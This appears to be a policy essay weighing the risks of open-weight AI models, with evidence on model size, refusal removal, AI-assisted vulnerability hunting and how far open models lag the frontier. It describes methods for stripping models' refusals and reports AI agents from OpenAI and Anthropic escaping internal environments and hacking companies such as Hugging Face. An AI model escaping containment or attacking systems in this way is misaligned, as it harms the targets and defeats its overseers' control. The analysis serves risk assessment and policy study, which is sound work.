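Alexander thinks voters and officials dislike paying to prevent a disaster they haven't seen, then overreact once something has happened. His examples are the September 11 attacks, COVID-19 and the break-in at Hugging Face. He concludes that campaigners should demand action in advance only when waiting for the first visible harm would be too late. He thinks a takeover by a superintelligent AI meets that condition, because a clever enough system would hide its intentions until it was sure of winning. In his view criminal misuse doesn't meet it, since criminals would cause smaller harms long before they could cause a catastrophe.

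Alexander expects hacking to cause billions of dollars in damage, lawsuits against careless companies, and then a panic in which governments ban open models. He finds biological attacks more frightening, but points out that most people who attempt them are bad at it. In Wikipedia's list of biological attacks by people not acting for a government, the median number of deaths is zero. Familiar agents such as anthrax and ricin also don't scale up well. And AI will make attackers twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times more effective. A campaign of anthrax letters might then kill two people instead of one, and he thinks that would be enough to make a government act.

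Finally, Alexander argues that an early campaign against open weights would fail. He says their supporters are numerous, powerful and sure that they are right, so fighting them now would use up the goodwill that AI safety advocates need for problems that will come without warning. Greenblatt made much the same political argument in 2025. Alexander would still support policies that are good for other reasons and happen to hurt open models, as long as their advocates admit the damage.

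He knows that this means accepting some expensive hacks and perhaps some deaths. He also thinks supporters of open weights have a case, because people can truly own the AI they use only if its weights are open, and that could matter a great deal for their independence if AI becomes central to the economy. He thinks waiting does relatively little harm, so supporters deserve the chance to prove him wrong.

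### Would the warning come in time?

Computer security has provided an early test. A few weeks after Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights, Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, argued that little seemed to have changed. He thought the world would have been "more or less fine" even if Claude Mythos Preview had leaked in April. A rush of serious vulnerability disclosures, which people called Black October, followed. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely kept to his view but admitted he was nervous about it. He now expects the software industry to need an expensive change in how it works. He also notes that finding a flaw is only one of several steps in an attack.

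This fits Alexander's expectation that harm from hacking will build up before it becomes catastrophic. His political prediction has less support so far. *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that members of Congress demanded urgent action after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. But the White House's new testing framework is voluntary, and The Next Web reported that it did not yet cover open models. Mozilla wrote in September that Washington had debated banning open weights and decided against it. This doesn't refute Alexander, because a closed company's models attacked Hugging Face, and nobody has yet shown that an open model caused a disaster of the kind he expects.

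Alexander acknowledges that biology is the harder case. Attempts at biological terrorism are so rare, and AI is improving so fast, that there may be no attempts between the time when models make attackers twice as effective and the time when they make them a thousand times as effective. Suppose that serious attempts happen independently, once every two years on average, and that this interval lasts one year. The chance of seeing none in that year is about 61%. Alexander replies that AI will make attempts more frequent as well as more deadly. If it tripled their frequency, the chance of no warning would fall to about 22%, which is much better but still uncomfortable when the alternative to a warning is a pandemic. He adds that hacking alone should get people's attention. That may be true, but a government could easily respond to a wave of hacking with rules about hacking and leave biology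 for later.

A warning also has to be recognisable. The operator of a closed model may have records of what an attacker asked it. Someone can run a small model on a home computer without leaving records with any company, so investigators might never learn that AI was involved. People can also make the mistakes behind an attack well before the first incident. *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (Casper, Kamachee, Weinstock and colleagues, 2026) examines how choices by developers, distributors and governments could contribute to such an event.

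The most serious problem for Alexander's argument is that a ban after the first deaths would stop new models from appearing on Hugging Face but could not recall the old ones. Those who favour waiting are therefore betting that society can live permanently with the most capable model released before the ban, including whatever people later add to it by fine-tuning. The risk grows with delay. Mozilla estimates that the length of the tasks open models can complete doubles every 3.9 months. At that rate, if a government took a year to respond, open models could by then complete tasks about eight times as long.

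The bet is safer for small models because they start out less capable, but they are the hardest to contain if it goes wrong. Kimi K3 needs dozens of linked processors, so a government could at least watch the companies that rent out such machines. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that controls can still work after developers have lost control of the weights, but only at the right chokepoints. There are hardly any such chokepoints for a model that runs on a gaming PC.

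### Frontier development as the main danger

Some people who expect AI to be catastrophic think the whole argument is about the wrong models. *Open Weight Models are not the immediate problem* (danielms, 2026) takes this view. Its pseudonymous writer, who discloses working for a company that serves open-weight models, thinks the biggest danger is recursive self-improvement. AI systems would help build more capable successors, which would do the same, until people could no longer contain the result.

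On this view, open models are not the ones to worry about, because they aren't intelligent enough to start the process and can't work on their own for long enough. The companies and hobbyists who use them also lack the enormous computing power that AI research requires. The leading companies have unreleased models that are far better at AI research than the open ones, and danielms thinks the gap is probably widening. The proposed remedy is to stop frontier development by law, since the companies will not restrain themselves. Such a law would not need to ban open models. danielms points to a bill by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar that would permanently ban artificial superintelligence and set up a federal department to police the industry (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*).

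The argument doesn't depend on the employer's obvious interest, and recent events support part of the argument. Hiscott and colleagues report that agents from OpenAI and Anthropic escaped supposedly secure internal environments and hacked into companies. A rule about open weights would not have stopped OpenAI's unreleased models from attacking Hugging Face. Amodei partly agrees, since he considers secret models in the hands of authoritarian governments a greater danger than the misuse of models.

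Gold (2026), in *An open letter to Dario*, goes further and proposes a law requiring companies to publish the weights of every model they offer to the public, though they could keep research models private. Gold says the law would slow AI development and require a real sacrifice from Anthropic. It probably would leave companies less money for their next model, because rivals could sell access to the current one without having paid to train it. But it would also give every publicly available frontier model to anyone with enough hardware to run it, so it makes sense only if misuse is a much smaller danger than the AI race.

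The frontier-first view addresses only one of the dangers. Someone can use a model to plan a biological attack even if the model could never improve itself. Stopping frontier development would also make the question of open models more urgent. If the leading companies stopped tomorrow and open developers carried on, open models would reach the same level within months. Governments would then have to decide whether people could safely download models that capable, or extend the stop to open developers. danielms may be right about which problem is most immediate, but it isn't safe to ignore the other.

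### The questions in dispute

These positions differ partly over values, such as how much risk of death people should accept to be independent of large companies. But much of the disagreement is about facts, and four factual questions matter most for small and medium models.

- **Does size track danger?** If it does, governments can exempt small models by parameter count and spare their developers the cost of testing. If small models can acquire dangerous abilities, Amodei's exemption has to depend on tests, and Alexander's ban might come too late to contain them.
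- **How long does the capability lag last?** Alexander relies on the lag for time to prepare, and danielms relies on it to show that open models cannot start a runaway process. A lag of a few weeks would undermine both arguments, while a lag of several years for small models would make free release much easier to defend.
- **What does a release add?** Papadatos is right to object to a release if it gives attackers something they could not get before. If they already have equally good tools, withholding one more model mainly inconveniences everyone else.
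- **How large are the benefits?** Greenblatt would tolerate a very harmful release because he thinks open weights help researchers to prevent something worse. If researchers and defenders could do the same work with smaller models, or with special access to closed ones, he would have much less reason to accept the deaths.

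## Does a smaller model mean a less dangerous one?

Parameter count would be the easiest way to pick out the models that Amodei wants to exempt from testing, because a developer knows it before any testing. Among models that one company releases at about the same time, the smaller ones usually have weaker dangerous abilities. The link between size and dangerous abilities is much weaker among models from different companies or different years, and it hardly exists for models built for a single purpose, such as working with DNA.

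### Tests on models of ten sizes

The most direct evidence that danger grows with size comes from the nonprofit Far.ai. In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) tested two families of open-weight models, Meta's Llama 3 and Alibaba's Qwen2.5, at ten sizes from 0.5 billion to 405 billion parameters. They tested each model before and after removing its trained refusals, to see what it could do for someone who had removed them.

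They used two methods to remove the models' refusals. One was fine-tuning on 51 harmful requests paired with helpful answers. The other, refusal ablation, involves no training. It finds a pattern in the model's internal activity that goes with refusing, then edits the weights so that the pattern can't occur. They also tested whether ordinary users might weaken the refusals by accident, and found that fine-tuning on harmless data often did so.

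The tests measured knowledge and compliance separately. To test knowledge, the researchers used nearly 4,000 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and computer security from a benchmark called WMDP. The questions are harmless in themselves but cover knowledge related to weapons and cyberattacks. Guessing would score 25%. To test compliance, the researchers wrote 1,111 openly harmful questions with the help of a language model, and used another model to judge whether each answer complied or refused. Multiplying the two results gives a rough score for what they call effective dangerous capabilities. Llama 405B, for example, answered 85% of the biology questions correctly and complied with 80% of the harmful biology questions after fine-tuning, for a score of 0.68.

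| Model | Biology | Chemistry | Cyber | Biology score × compliance, after harmful fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | 57% | 40% | 36% | 0.33 |
| Llama 3B | 66% | 46% | 40% | 0.47 |
| Llama 8B | 73% | 53% | 46% | 0.53 |
| Llama 70B | 82% | 65% | 57% | 0.64 |
| Llama 405B | 85% | 73% | 62% | 0.68 |
| Qwen 0.5B | 51% | 37% | 34% | 0.23 |
| Qwen 1.5B | 67% | 44% | 41% | 0.53 |
| Qwen 7B | 75% | 50% | 53% | 0.74 |
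| Qwen 32B | 81% | 61% | 61% | 0.78 |
| Qwen 72B | 84% | 64% | 63% | 0.77 |

Knowledge rose with model size in every subject in both families. Removing the refusals barely changed knowledge but greatly increased compliance. The 8-billion-parameter Llama complied with almost none of the harmful biology questions as Meta released it, and with 98% of them after refusal ablation. Dombrowski and colleagues call the difference between a model's scores before and after removal its safety gap, and found that it was wider in larger models.

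A model's score after its safeguards are removed is more useful to someone deciding whether to publish it than the gap between its scores before and after. In the Qwen family, the gap widened with size partly because the larger models refused more often to begin with. The smallest Qwen complied with 74% of the harmful biology questions before anyone altered it, so it had hardly any safeguards to remove.

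Comparing the two families also gives less support to the idea that larger models are more dangerous. Qwen 32B, which fits on a gaming card at 4 bits per parameter, scored within four points of Llama 405B in biology and within one point in computer security, though it was 12 points behind in chemistry. After the harmful fine-tuning, Qwen had a higher combined biology score than the Llama model, which is nearly 13 times larger, because Qwen complied more often. That may only mean that the fine-tuning worked better on Qwen. Still, a regulator who went by parameter count alone would have ranked these two models far apart, and their test results don't support that.

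Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge that these scores are a proxy. Both model families date from 2024, and the multiple-choice questions don't test planning and troubleshooting, which someone building a weapon would need help with. Careless tampering may also damage small models more than large ones. On harmless trivia questions, the harmful fine-tuning cut answer quality from 80% to 58% for the 1-billion-parameter Llama, but only from 97% to 92% for the 405-billion-parameter one. Refusal ablation avoided most of that damage at every size where it worked.

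### Small models and the flaws that Mythos found

The best-known evidence against a link between size and danger comes from computer security. When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, it presented several old software flaws the model had found. One had been in FreeBSD, an operating system used on servers, for 17 years. It let an outsider take complete control of machines running a file-sharing service.

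Within two days the security company AISLE published a reply, *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, in which its founder, Stanislav Fort, described giving the faulty FreeBSD function to eight much cheaper models. Each model had no tools and received a single request, with some background on how the function handles data from the network. All eight found the flaw and rated it serious. They included gpt-oss-20b, which has 3.6 billion active parameters and cost 11 cents per million tokens. Not all eight were small, open models. DeepSeek R1 has 671 billion parameters, and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite is a closed Google model. But gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3 32B and Gemma 4 31B can each run on a single gaming card.

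The models did much worse on a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, a related operating system. Finding it takes careful reasoning about what happens when numbers grow too large for the space a program gives them. The medium-size gpt-oss-120b worked out the whole flaw and proposed essentially the same repair that OpenBSD's developers had made. The far larger Kimi K2 worked out part of it. Qwen3 32B had done well on FreeBSD, but it said the OpenBSD code was "robust to such scenarios".

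Fort calls this pattern jagged, meaning a model's rank changes from task to task and doesn't rise smoothly with size or price. Larger models are uneven too. The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* reported that another company, Vidoc Security, tested whether two leading public models could find the OpenBSD flaw. Claude Opus 4.6 found it in all three attempts, while GPT-5.4 never did.

The main objection is that Fort had already done the hard part. An operating system contains millions of lines of code, and the models saw only the flawed function. For the OpenBSD flaw, the prompt also hinted at where the reasoning would go wrong. A commenter in *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found*, a discussion on an online forum, compared this to telling a needle from a single straw. Fort acknowledges that the results are an upper limit on what the models would do unaided,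 but argues that a well-designed search program would narrow down the code in the same way.

Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) tested how much isolating the code mattered. The company, which sells code-scanning tools, gave five models the whole file containing each flaw and asked them to find the vulnerability, eight times per model. No model gave a fully correct answer for either flaw. The models did much better when Semgrep supplied only the relevant function. This is good evidence that isolating the code made Fort's test much easier. It is weaker evidence that the small models failed because of their size, since three of the five were leading closed models and they also failed on whole files. On the OpenBSD file, Qwen 3.6-plus, one of two models that Semgrep classed as open-source, came closest.

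False alarms were another problem. Fort gave six of the models the repaired version of the FreeBSD function, three times each. They wrongly reported a flaw in 12 of the 18 runs, and only gpt-oss-120b was right every time. Frontier models raise false alarms too. According to Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026), the security company Palo Alto Networks found that about 30% of the flaws that Mythos and two other frontier models reported in its products were not real. That figure isn't directly comparable with Fort's, since it comes from searches of entire products, but it suggests that the small models were worse only in degree.

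If the concern is attacks, the most important objection is that a model that can find a flaw may not be able to exploit it. Mythos wrote a working attack on FreeBSD by itself. Fort asked the cheaper models how they would exploit the flaw, and most gave plausible plans, but none wrote or ran an attack. The attack code was more than three times too long for the space available, and Mythos got around this by splitting it across 15 requests. None of the other models proposed this, though some suggested alternatives that Fort didn't test. He accepts that models like Mythos may have a real advantage at exploiting flaws.

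### A scan of two operating systems

In *System Over Model*, Fort answered the complaint about isolated code with a larger experiment, using a simple program that scans every file in a codebase separately. One request to a cheap model produces a short briefing on the file, including where outside data enters it. A second request uses the briefing to look for bugs. The program then puts each suspected bug through several rounds of sceptical review, in which the model can search the rest of the code for evidence.

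The scanner found the known FreeBSD flaw, in a file of 1,653 lines, in two of three runs with gpt-oss-20b and in all three with gpt-oss-120b. With either model, it raised no false alarm about that flaw on the repaired file, whereas gpt-oss-20b had done so every time when Fort asked it directly, without the scanner. Qwen3 32B, the larger of the two small models, found the flaw only once. The samples are tiny, but the improvement on the repaired code came from software around the model, which any attacker could write or download.

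AISLE then scanned the core of FreeBSD, about 35,000 files and 7.5 million lines of code. Hundreds of suspected bugs survived the automatic review, and Fort's team examined the 30 to 40 most promising ones using other AI coding tools. Some were real. A FreeBSD maintainer confirmed one and prepared a fix, and the project's security team began investigating a memory error that appeared to be 26 years old. When Fort later tried the open models on the file with the memory error, gpt-oss-20b found the error in all three runs. The weekend's work, including a scan of OpenBSD, cost less than $100 in fees.

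So cheap models can find real flaws without a person telling them where to look, but the experiment has clear limits. The model that made the new discoveries was GPT-5.4-nano, a closed OpenAI model whose size is not public. The prompts were tuned for memory errors in C and C++ code. Fort expects that the scanner would miss most of 15 flaws that AISLE had found in the encryption library OpenSSL, which are more complex. The benchmark results also leave out the OpenBSD flaw that most models failed on in his first test. People and better tools had to sort the real bugs from the rest.

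AISLE has a commercial interest in Fort's conclusion that the system around a model matters more than the model itself. It sells a system for finding and fixing vulnerabilities that can use many different models. If Fort is right, that product is valuable and customers don't need privileged access to Mythos. But he published the prompts, the models' answers and the scanner, and he added the embarrassing test on repaired code to his own article. His finding about detection is probably sound. The broader claim about systems and models has much less support, at least for attacks.

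### A 35-billion-parameter model ahead of a 397-billion one

A benchmark by the independent researcher Noah Lebovic tests whether models can carry out attacks, which Fort's first test did not. It has ten practice break-ins, with targets such as an online shop, a bank and a camera. A model gets a perfect score on a target only if it finds the flaw and exploits it without help. In results from April 2026, Alibaba's Qwen3.6-35B-A3B outperformed a predecessor with 397 billion parameters.

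The older model needs about 200 GB of memory even at 4 bits per parameter, which requires a server, while the next generation does this kind of work better on a gaming card. Ten scenarios are too few to measure the difference precisely, and practice targets are easier than a company's defended network. But the comparison is still useful because both models come from the same developer, so newer training probably explains most of the difference.

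Testing models one at a time can underestimate what attackers could do with them. In a follow-up, *DeepSeek v4 thinks different, which increases open-weight hacking capabilities*, Lebovic (2026) found that DeepSeek v4 Pro was worse at hacking than GLM-5.1 when each worked alone. But DeepSeek v4 Pro approached the targets differently, so the two together could do more than GLM-5.1 alone. Someone with several small models can combine them in the same way.

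### Why small models keep getting better

A model's parameter count limits how much it can store, but developers have never used that space very efficiently. They have been getting better at it by choosing cleaner and more relevant training text and by training small models for much longer than before. Epoch AI's *Frontier language models have become much smaller* describes how longer training and distillation let developers shrink even their leading models.

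Other gains come after training. A model that writes out its reasoning before it answers can solve harder problems with the same number of parameters, but it needs more time and memory. Software around a model can give it tools, split a big job into small ones and check the results, as AISLE's scanner did. Attackers can add these improvements to a model years after its release.

Researchers at Tsinghua University in Beijing have tried to measure the overall rate. Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Densing Law of LLMs*, define a model's capability density as

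capability density = effective parameters ÷ actual parameters

A model's effective parameter count is the number of parameters a standard reference model would need to get the same test scores. A model with 5 billion parameters that does as well as a reference model with 20 billion has a density of 4. The researchers trained a series of tiny reference models to work out how performance should rise with size, then compared publicly available models against that curve on five tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming.

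In the version they published in November 2025, which covers 51 open models, the highest density doubled about every 3.5 months between February 2023 and April 2025, according to Tsinghua University's *Sun Maosong's team proposes "Densing Law"*. Turned around, the number of parameters needed for a given score halves in that time:

parameters needed after *t* months = parameters needed now × 2^(−*t* ÷ 3.5)

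Suppose a model needs 280 billion parameters to reach a certain score today, which would require a server. At this rate, the same score would take 140 billion parameters after 3.5 months, 70 billion after 7 months and 35 billion after 10.5 months, when the model would fit on a gaming graphics card. If the score takes 2.8 trillion parameters today, the size of Kimi K3, getting down to 35 billion would take about 22 months.

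An independent comparison gives a similar figure. Scientific American reported that the smallest model to score over 60% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, had 540 billion parameters in 2022 and 3.8 billion in 2024. That is a 142-fold reduction, or just over seven halvings. If the two models came out two years apart, each halving took about 3.4 months on average.

The computing needed to train a model to a given standard has fallen more slowly than the computing needed to run one. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects three estimates, which imply that the training requirement halves every six to eight months. The difference makes sense, since developers often get a smaller model to the same standard by training it for longer. An attacker who downloads a small model benefits from the faster decline, because they only have to run it.

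There are good reasons not to extend the 3.5-month trend too confidently. It is based on the best model at each date, as measured by well-known tests whose questions may have leaked into the training data, and the measurements end in April 2025. Xiao and colleagues also found that models made by compressing larger ones usually had a lower density than the originals, so distillation doesn't always help as much as people expect. A model's success on a school-style mathematics test is also weak evidence that it can break into a company's network.

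### Facts still take up space

The number of parameters needed for at least one ability, recalling isolated facts, hasn't been falling. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) separates these facts from skills such as reasoning, which a better-trained model can fit into fewer parameters. A model can't work out the year an obscure museum opened, so it has to have stored the answer. Experiments suggest that a language model can store between two and four bits of factual knowledge per parameter. At two bits, a 30-billion-parameter model has room for about 7.5 GB of facts and Kimi K3 for about 700 GB.

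Li wrote 1,400 factual questions, ranging from common knowledge to very obscure details, and used them to test open-weight models with between 135 million and 1.6 trillion parameters. The number of correct answers rose closely with model size. For mixture-of-experts models, total parameters predicted it much better than active parameters did. Across 100 models with known release dates, newer ones scored no higher than older ones of the same size, within the margin of error. If factual knowledge had followed the trend that Xiao and colleagues found, scores at a given size would have risen by about 1.3 percentage points a month.

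Size therefore matters for some dangers. Someone trying to make a biological weapon might need rare practical details that a large model has memorised and a small one hasn't. But Li's questions concern things like founding dates and the work of computer scientists, so they don't show how much dangerous knowledge a small model holds. Qwen 32B's 81% in biology suggests that it can hold a lot. A small model can also look things up if its user gives it a search engine or a library of papers. It then needs to understand and apply the material, and the model size needed to do that has been shrinking.

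### Models built for biology

For some specialised models, parameter count is almost useless as a guide to danger. AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, has fewer than 100 million parameters, less than a tenth as many as the full GPT-2. It revolutionised its field in 2021, and far larger chatbots of the time couldn't do the same job. A model that learns only one kind of data doesn't need parameters for unrelated subjects such as French grammar.

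Evo 2 is the most relevant example for biological risk. The Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, released it in February 2025 with NVIDIA and several universities, and published the weights. Its main versions have 7 billion and 40 billion parameters, which is small and barely medium for a language model. Evo 2 learned from about 9.3 trillion letters of DNA from across the living world, in roughly the way a language model learns from text. It can predict whether a mutation is likely to be harmful, and it can write new DNA sequences. Researchers want to use it to study genetic disease and design useful organisms.

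Evo 2's developers saw that its abilities might also help someone alter a dangerous virus, so they left the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, which include people, other animals and plants, out of its training data. They reported that the model did poorly on such viruses as a result. Because Evo 2 is open, James Black and colleagues could test how well this precaution would last. In 2025 they fine-tuned the model on viral data of the kind that had been left out, and found that it regained part of the missing ability. The fine-tuned model could still only make predictions about sequences. Turning a sequence into a working virus takes laboratory skill, equipment and materials that no model supplies.

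Specialised models and chatbots also create different risks. A chatbot might help an amateur through steps that a trained scientist already knows, which is the kind of help Anthropic's criterion for biological weapons addresses. Evo 2 is of little use to an amateur, but it might let an expert do something that was previously too difficult. Parameter count predicts the first risk poorly and the second hardly at all. A government that exempted every model under 35 billion parameters would exempt the smaller Evo 2 along with thousands of harmless chatbots.

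### Long operations and narrow tasks

Among general language models, size seems to matter most when a model has to work alone for a long time, partly because errors compound. If a model gets each step right with probability *p* and can't recover from mistakes, its chance of finishing a task with *n* steps is *p*ⁿ. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time would finish a five-step task 95% of the time, compared with 86% for a model that gets each step right 97% of the time. On a hundred-step task, the figures are 37% and 5%.

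Real models can notice some of their mistakes and try again, but small ones appear to be worse at that too. *Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks* (November 2026) tested twelve set-ups of open models that people can run on their own machines. Each set-up had three attempts at ten tasks, and each task was to produce an input file that triggered a known flaw. In almost every run, the model named the faulty function and the missing check. Many runs still failed because the model couldn't build exactly the right file, or learned nothing when a file didn't work. No model with fewer than 27 billion parameters succeeded on any of the tasks that separated strong set-ups from weak ones.

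That result supports both sides. Larger models were clearly better at turning a correct diagnosis into something that works. But the models that passed the 27-billion-parameter mark can still run on a gaming graphics card, and rounding their weights to save memory made no clear difference to what they could solve. If capability density keeps rising, the size needed will also fall.

AISI found that open models were further behind closed ones on simulated networks, where an attack takes many linked steps, than on narrow cyber tasks. It treats this as weaker evidence because it had few such networks, and it couldn't tell whether models got stuck for lack of hacking skill or persistence. GLM-5.3, the open model that Anthropic's researchers found able to build complete attacks, is large, with more than 20 times as many parameters as any small model.

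Narrow tasks also favour small models because users can often try again after a failure. A model that finds a certain flaw in only 20% of attempts will find it at least once in ten attempts about 89% of the time, if the attempts are independent. Semgrep points out that ten runs of a model at a tenth of the price can still be a good deal. Retrying works when someone can check each answer quickly, for example by seeing whether a program crashes. It works badly inside a company's network, where one clumsy attempt may alert the security team, and worse in a laboratory, where a failed experiment can waste weeks. The tasks on which small models are most dangerous are therefore likely to be short, easy to repeat and easy to check, as much vulnerability-hunting is.

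## How long open models stay behind the frontier

Better training lets newer models match older ones with far fewer parameters, so an ability that first appears in a closed frontier model will probably reach open models after a delay, called the capability lag. The best open-weight models have recently been about 4 to 6 months behind the best closed ones on general tests and 4 to 7 months behind on hacking tests. Models that fit on one gaming graphics card were 6 to 12 months behind in 2025, and their lag on dangerous skills is probably longer.

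### How researchers measure a lag

Researchers give open and closed models the same tests, find the earliest closed model that did as well as the open one, and count the months between the two release dates. If an open model released in June matches a closed model released in February, the open model is four months behind.

Any single benchmark is a noisy measure of capability, so Epoch AI combines many of them into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. Epoch AI calculates that the frontier has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024.

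The scores have wide margins of error, and the estimated lag depends on how researchers account for them. Moonshot's open model Kimi K2.6, from April 2026, scored 151.6. Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro, released five months earlier, scored 153.5. If the two scores are compared directly, K2.6 had still not caught up. Epoch uses a more lenient rule. It resamples the benchmark results many times, recalculates both scores each time, and counts the open model as having matched the closed one if it scores higher in at least 5% of the samples.

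Even careful measurements understate the lag, for two reasons. Companies leave some of their best models unreleased, as OpenAI did with the ones that broke into Hugging Face's systems, so the true frontier is ahead of the measured one. Developers also tune models to well-known benchmarks, which raises their scores more than their usefulness. Epoch thinks open developers do this more, since open models tend to do worse than closed ones on private tests.

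Estimates of how far open models lag behind the frontier can be too long, because tests may not bring out everything the models can do. Testers usually run an open model much as it was released, while its users can spend years fine-tuning it or building software around it. AISI didn't try to get the best possible performance out of the open models it tested, and says it probably underestimated them slightly.

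### General lags

In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that open models had lagged the frontier by an average of about three months since January 2023, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. The lag has varied widely. DeepSeek-V2 caught up with GPT-4 only after about 14 months, but Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was level with the best closed model of mid-2024 until OpenAI released o1-mini that September.

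In a new estimate published in May 2026, Epoch AI found that open models were an average of four months behind the frontier between 1 January and 28 May. For each day, it measured how far back one had to go to find a frontier model that was not significantly better than the best open model available. Four months was well within the earlier range, and Epoch had changed its method, so the estimate doesn't show that open models are falling further behind.

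When Epoch required the open model's score to be strictly higher, the average rose to six months. That is probably closer to what most people mean by catching up. Open models were 8 points behind on average, which is nearly seven months of progress for a frontier that rises 14 points a year. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of its research on the subject, reports that in September 2026 open models were also about seven months behind on a less familiar kind of test, reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly. Weaker image processing may explain some of that gap, but developers are also less likely to have tuned their models for this task.

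The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also found a lag of about six months. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) compares that model, released in June, with OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released in December. Z.ai had rated GLM-5.2 higher, placing it between Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. CAISI agreed that GLM-5.2 was probably the strongest open model for coding, but the model did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6 on CAISI's own private software test.

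CAISI's scores show how much the choice of test matters:

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (public, science questions) | 91.4% | 90.9% | 95.5% |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (public, school mathematics) | 98.6% | 97.1% | 100% |
| SWE-bench Verified (public, software repairs) | 75.3% | 87.1% | 81.0% |
| PortBench (private, rewriting programs in another language) | 41.7% | 60.7% | 78.0% |
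| ExploitBench (public, writing attacks) | 21.4% | 38.1% | 40.7% |

The first two rows show little or no lag, but those tests are too easy to separate the three models, which all get nearly everything right. Tuning may also explain part of the contrast with PortBench. Because PortBench is both private and much harder, its result alone can't show how much GLM-5.2 gained from practice on public questions.

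### Models that fit on one gaming card

The best evidence on small models is still a study from August 2025. Epoch AI drew one trend line through the best models that could run on a single gaming card and another through the frontier, then measured the distance between them on four scales:

| Measure | Average lag |
|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a combination of tests | 6.3 months |
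| MMLU-Pro, questions on many academic subjects | 7.3 months |
| GPQA-Diamond, graduate-level science questions | 7.4 months |
| LM Arena, where users vote for the better of two answers | 12.4 months |

Epoch warns that the real lag may be somewhat longer, because small open models are more likely to be optimised for particular benchmarks. The longest lag in the table is on the measure closest to everyday use, which fits that warning. But small models were improving faster than the frontier on LM Arena, gaining 125 points a year compared with the frontier's 80.

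Epoch's later data suggest that small models were still nearer to 12 months behind the frontier than to six. Alibaba released Qwen3.5 35B-A3B, a small model, in February 2026, and the hosted version scored 144.9 on the Capabilities Index. The frontier had reached about that level 11 months earlier with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which scored 144.6 in a separate Epoch table. When Qwen3.5 came out, the frontier was at 156.6, almost 12 points higher. This estimate rests on one model, whose score has an error range of about ten points, and Epoch's lenient rule might give a shorter lag.

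### Government tests of hacking ability

General scores don't reliably show whether a model can attack a computer network, so the British and American institutes test that separately. In July 2026, AISI reported that the leading open models were 4 to 7 months behind the closed frontier on cyber skills. In its internal tests of open models from January to September 2025, the gap had been 6 to 10 months.

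The first of AISI's two kinds of test was a set of 70 narrow tasks, such as finding a flaw, breaking weak cryptography or working out what an unfamiliar program does. Eighteen were suitable for someone with a technical background but little security experience, 25 for an apprentice, 19 for a practitioner and 8 for an expert. Each model had five attempts at each task. At every level of difficulty, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were both about four months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro, another large Chinese model, matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older. In CAISI's separate tests, GLM-5.2 also matched Opus 4.6.

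The second kind of test was a simulated break-in on "The Last Ones", an imitation company network with about 20 machines. A complete attack takes 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, a model nearly seven months older. It matched Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not a frontier model for hacking.

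The open models were much cheaper at their developers' advertised prices:

| Model | One full run of the simulated attack | Each narrow task solved |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about $85 | $15.17 |
| GLM-5.2 | about $46 | $6.12 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | about $85 | $12.50 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | $1.19 | $0.28 |

The task prices cover only tasks that both models in a pair (Opus 4.6 with GLM-5.2, and Opus 4.5 with V4-Pro) solved every time. For the price of one Opus 4.5 run, an attacker could run V4-Pro about 70 times. Repeated runs help with a task that V4-Pro sometimes solves, but not with one where it always gets stuck at the same step. Measuring the lag by skill alone therefore misses how much cheaper each attempt becomes when open models catch up.

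The two institutes then tested Kimi K3 together. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model reached step 17 of the 32-step simulated attack on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the most capable American models. Kimi K3 completed the full attack in one of its ten attempts, while the two best closed models did so in six and seven out of ten.

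Kimi K3 succeeded in one of ten attempts, which shows that it can complete the simulation, but its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. The institutes concluded that the model could attack a small, weakly defended company network by itself if someone gave it a way in. They also noted that the simulation has no defenders watching, no penalty for setting off alarms, and a route to the end that its designers built in.

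Kimi K3 was much weaker at writing attacks on well-protected software. ExploitBench contains 41 recent flaws in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs code from websites. The most serious result is an attack that lets an outsider run any program. Kimi K3 achieved this for none of the flaws, while the best closed models did so for 20 on average. Kimi K3's overall score of 32% was still higher than GLM-5.2's 24%.

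The institutes didn't say how many months Kimi K3 was behind the frontier, and they called their results preliminary. They tested the closed models with some safeguards switched off. This is the right way to compare ability, but it means ordinary customers of those models couldn't have got the same results.

### GLM-5.3 and its developer's scores

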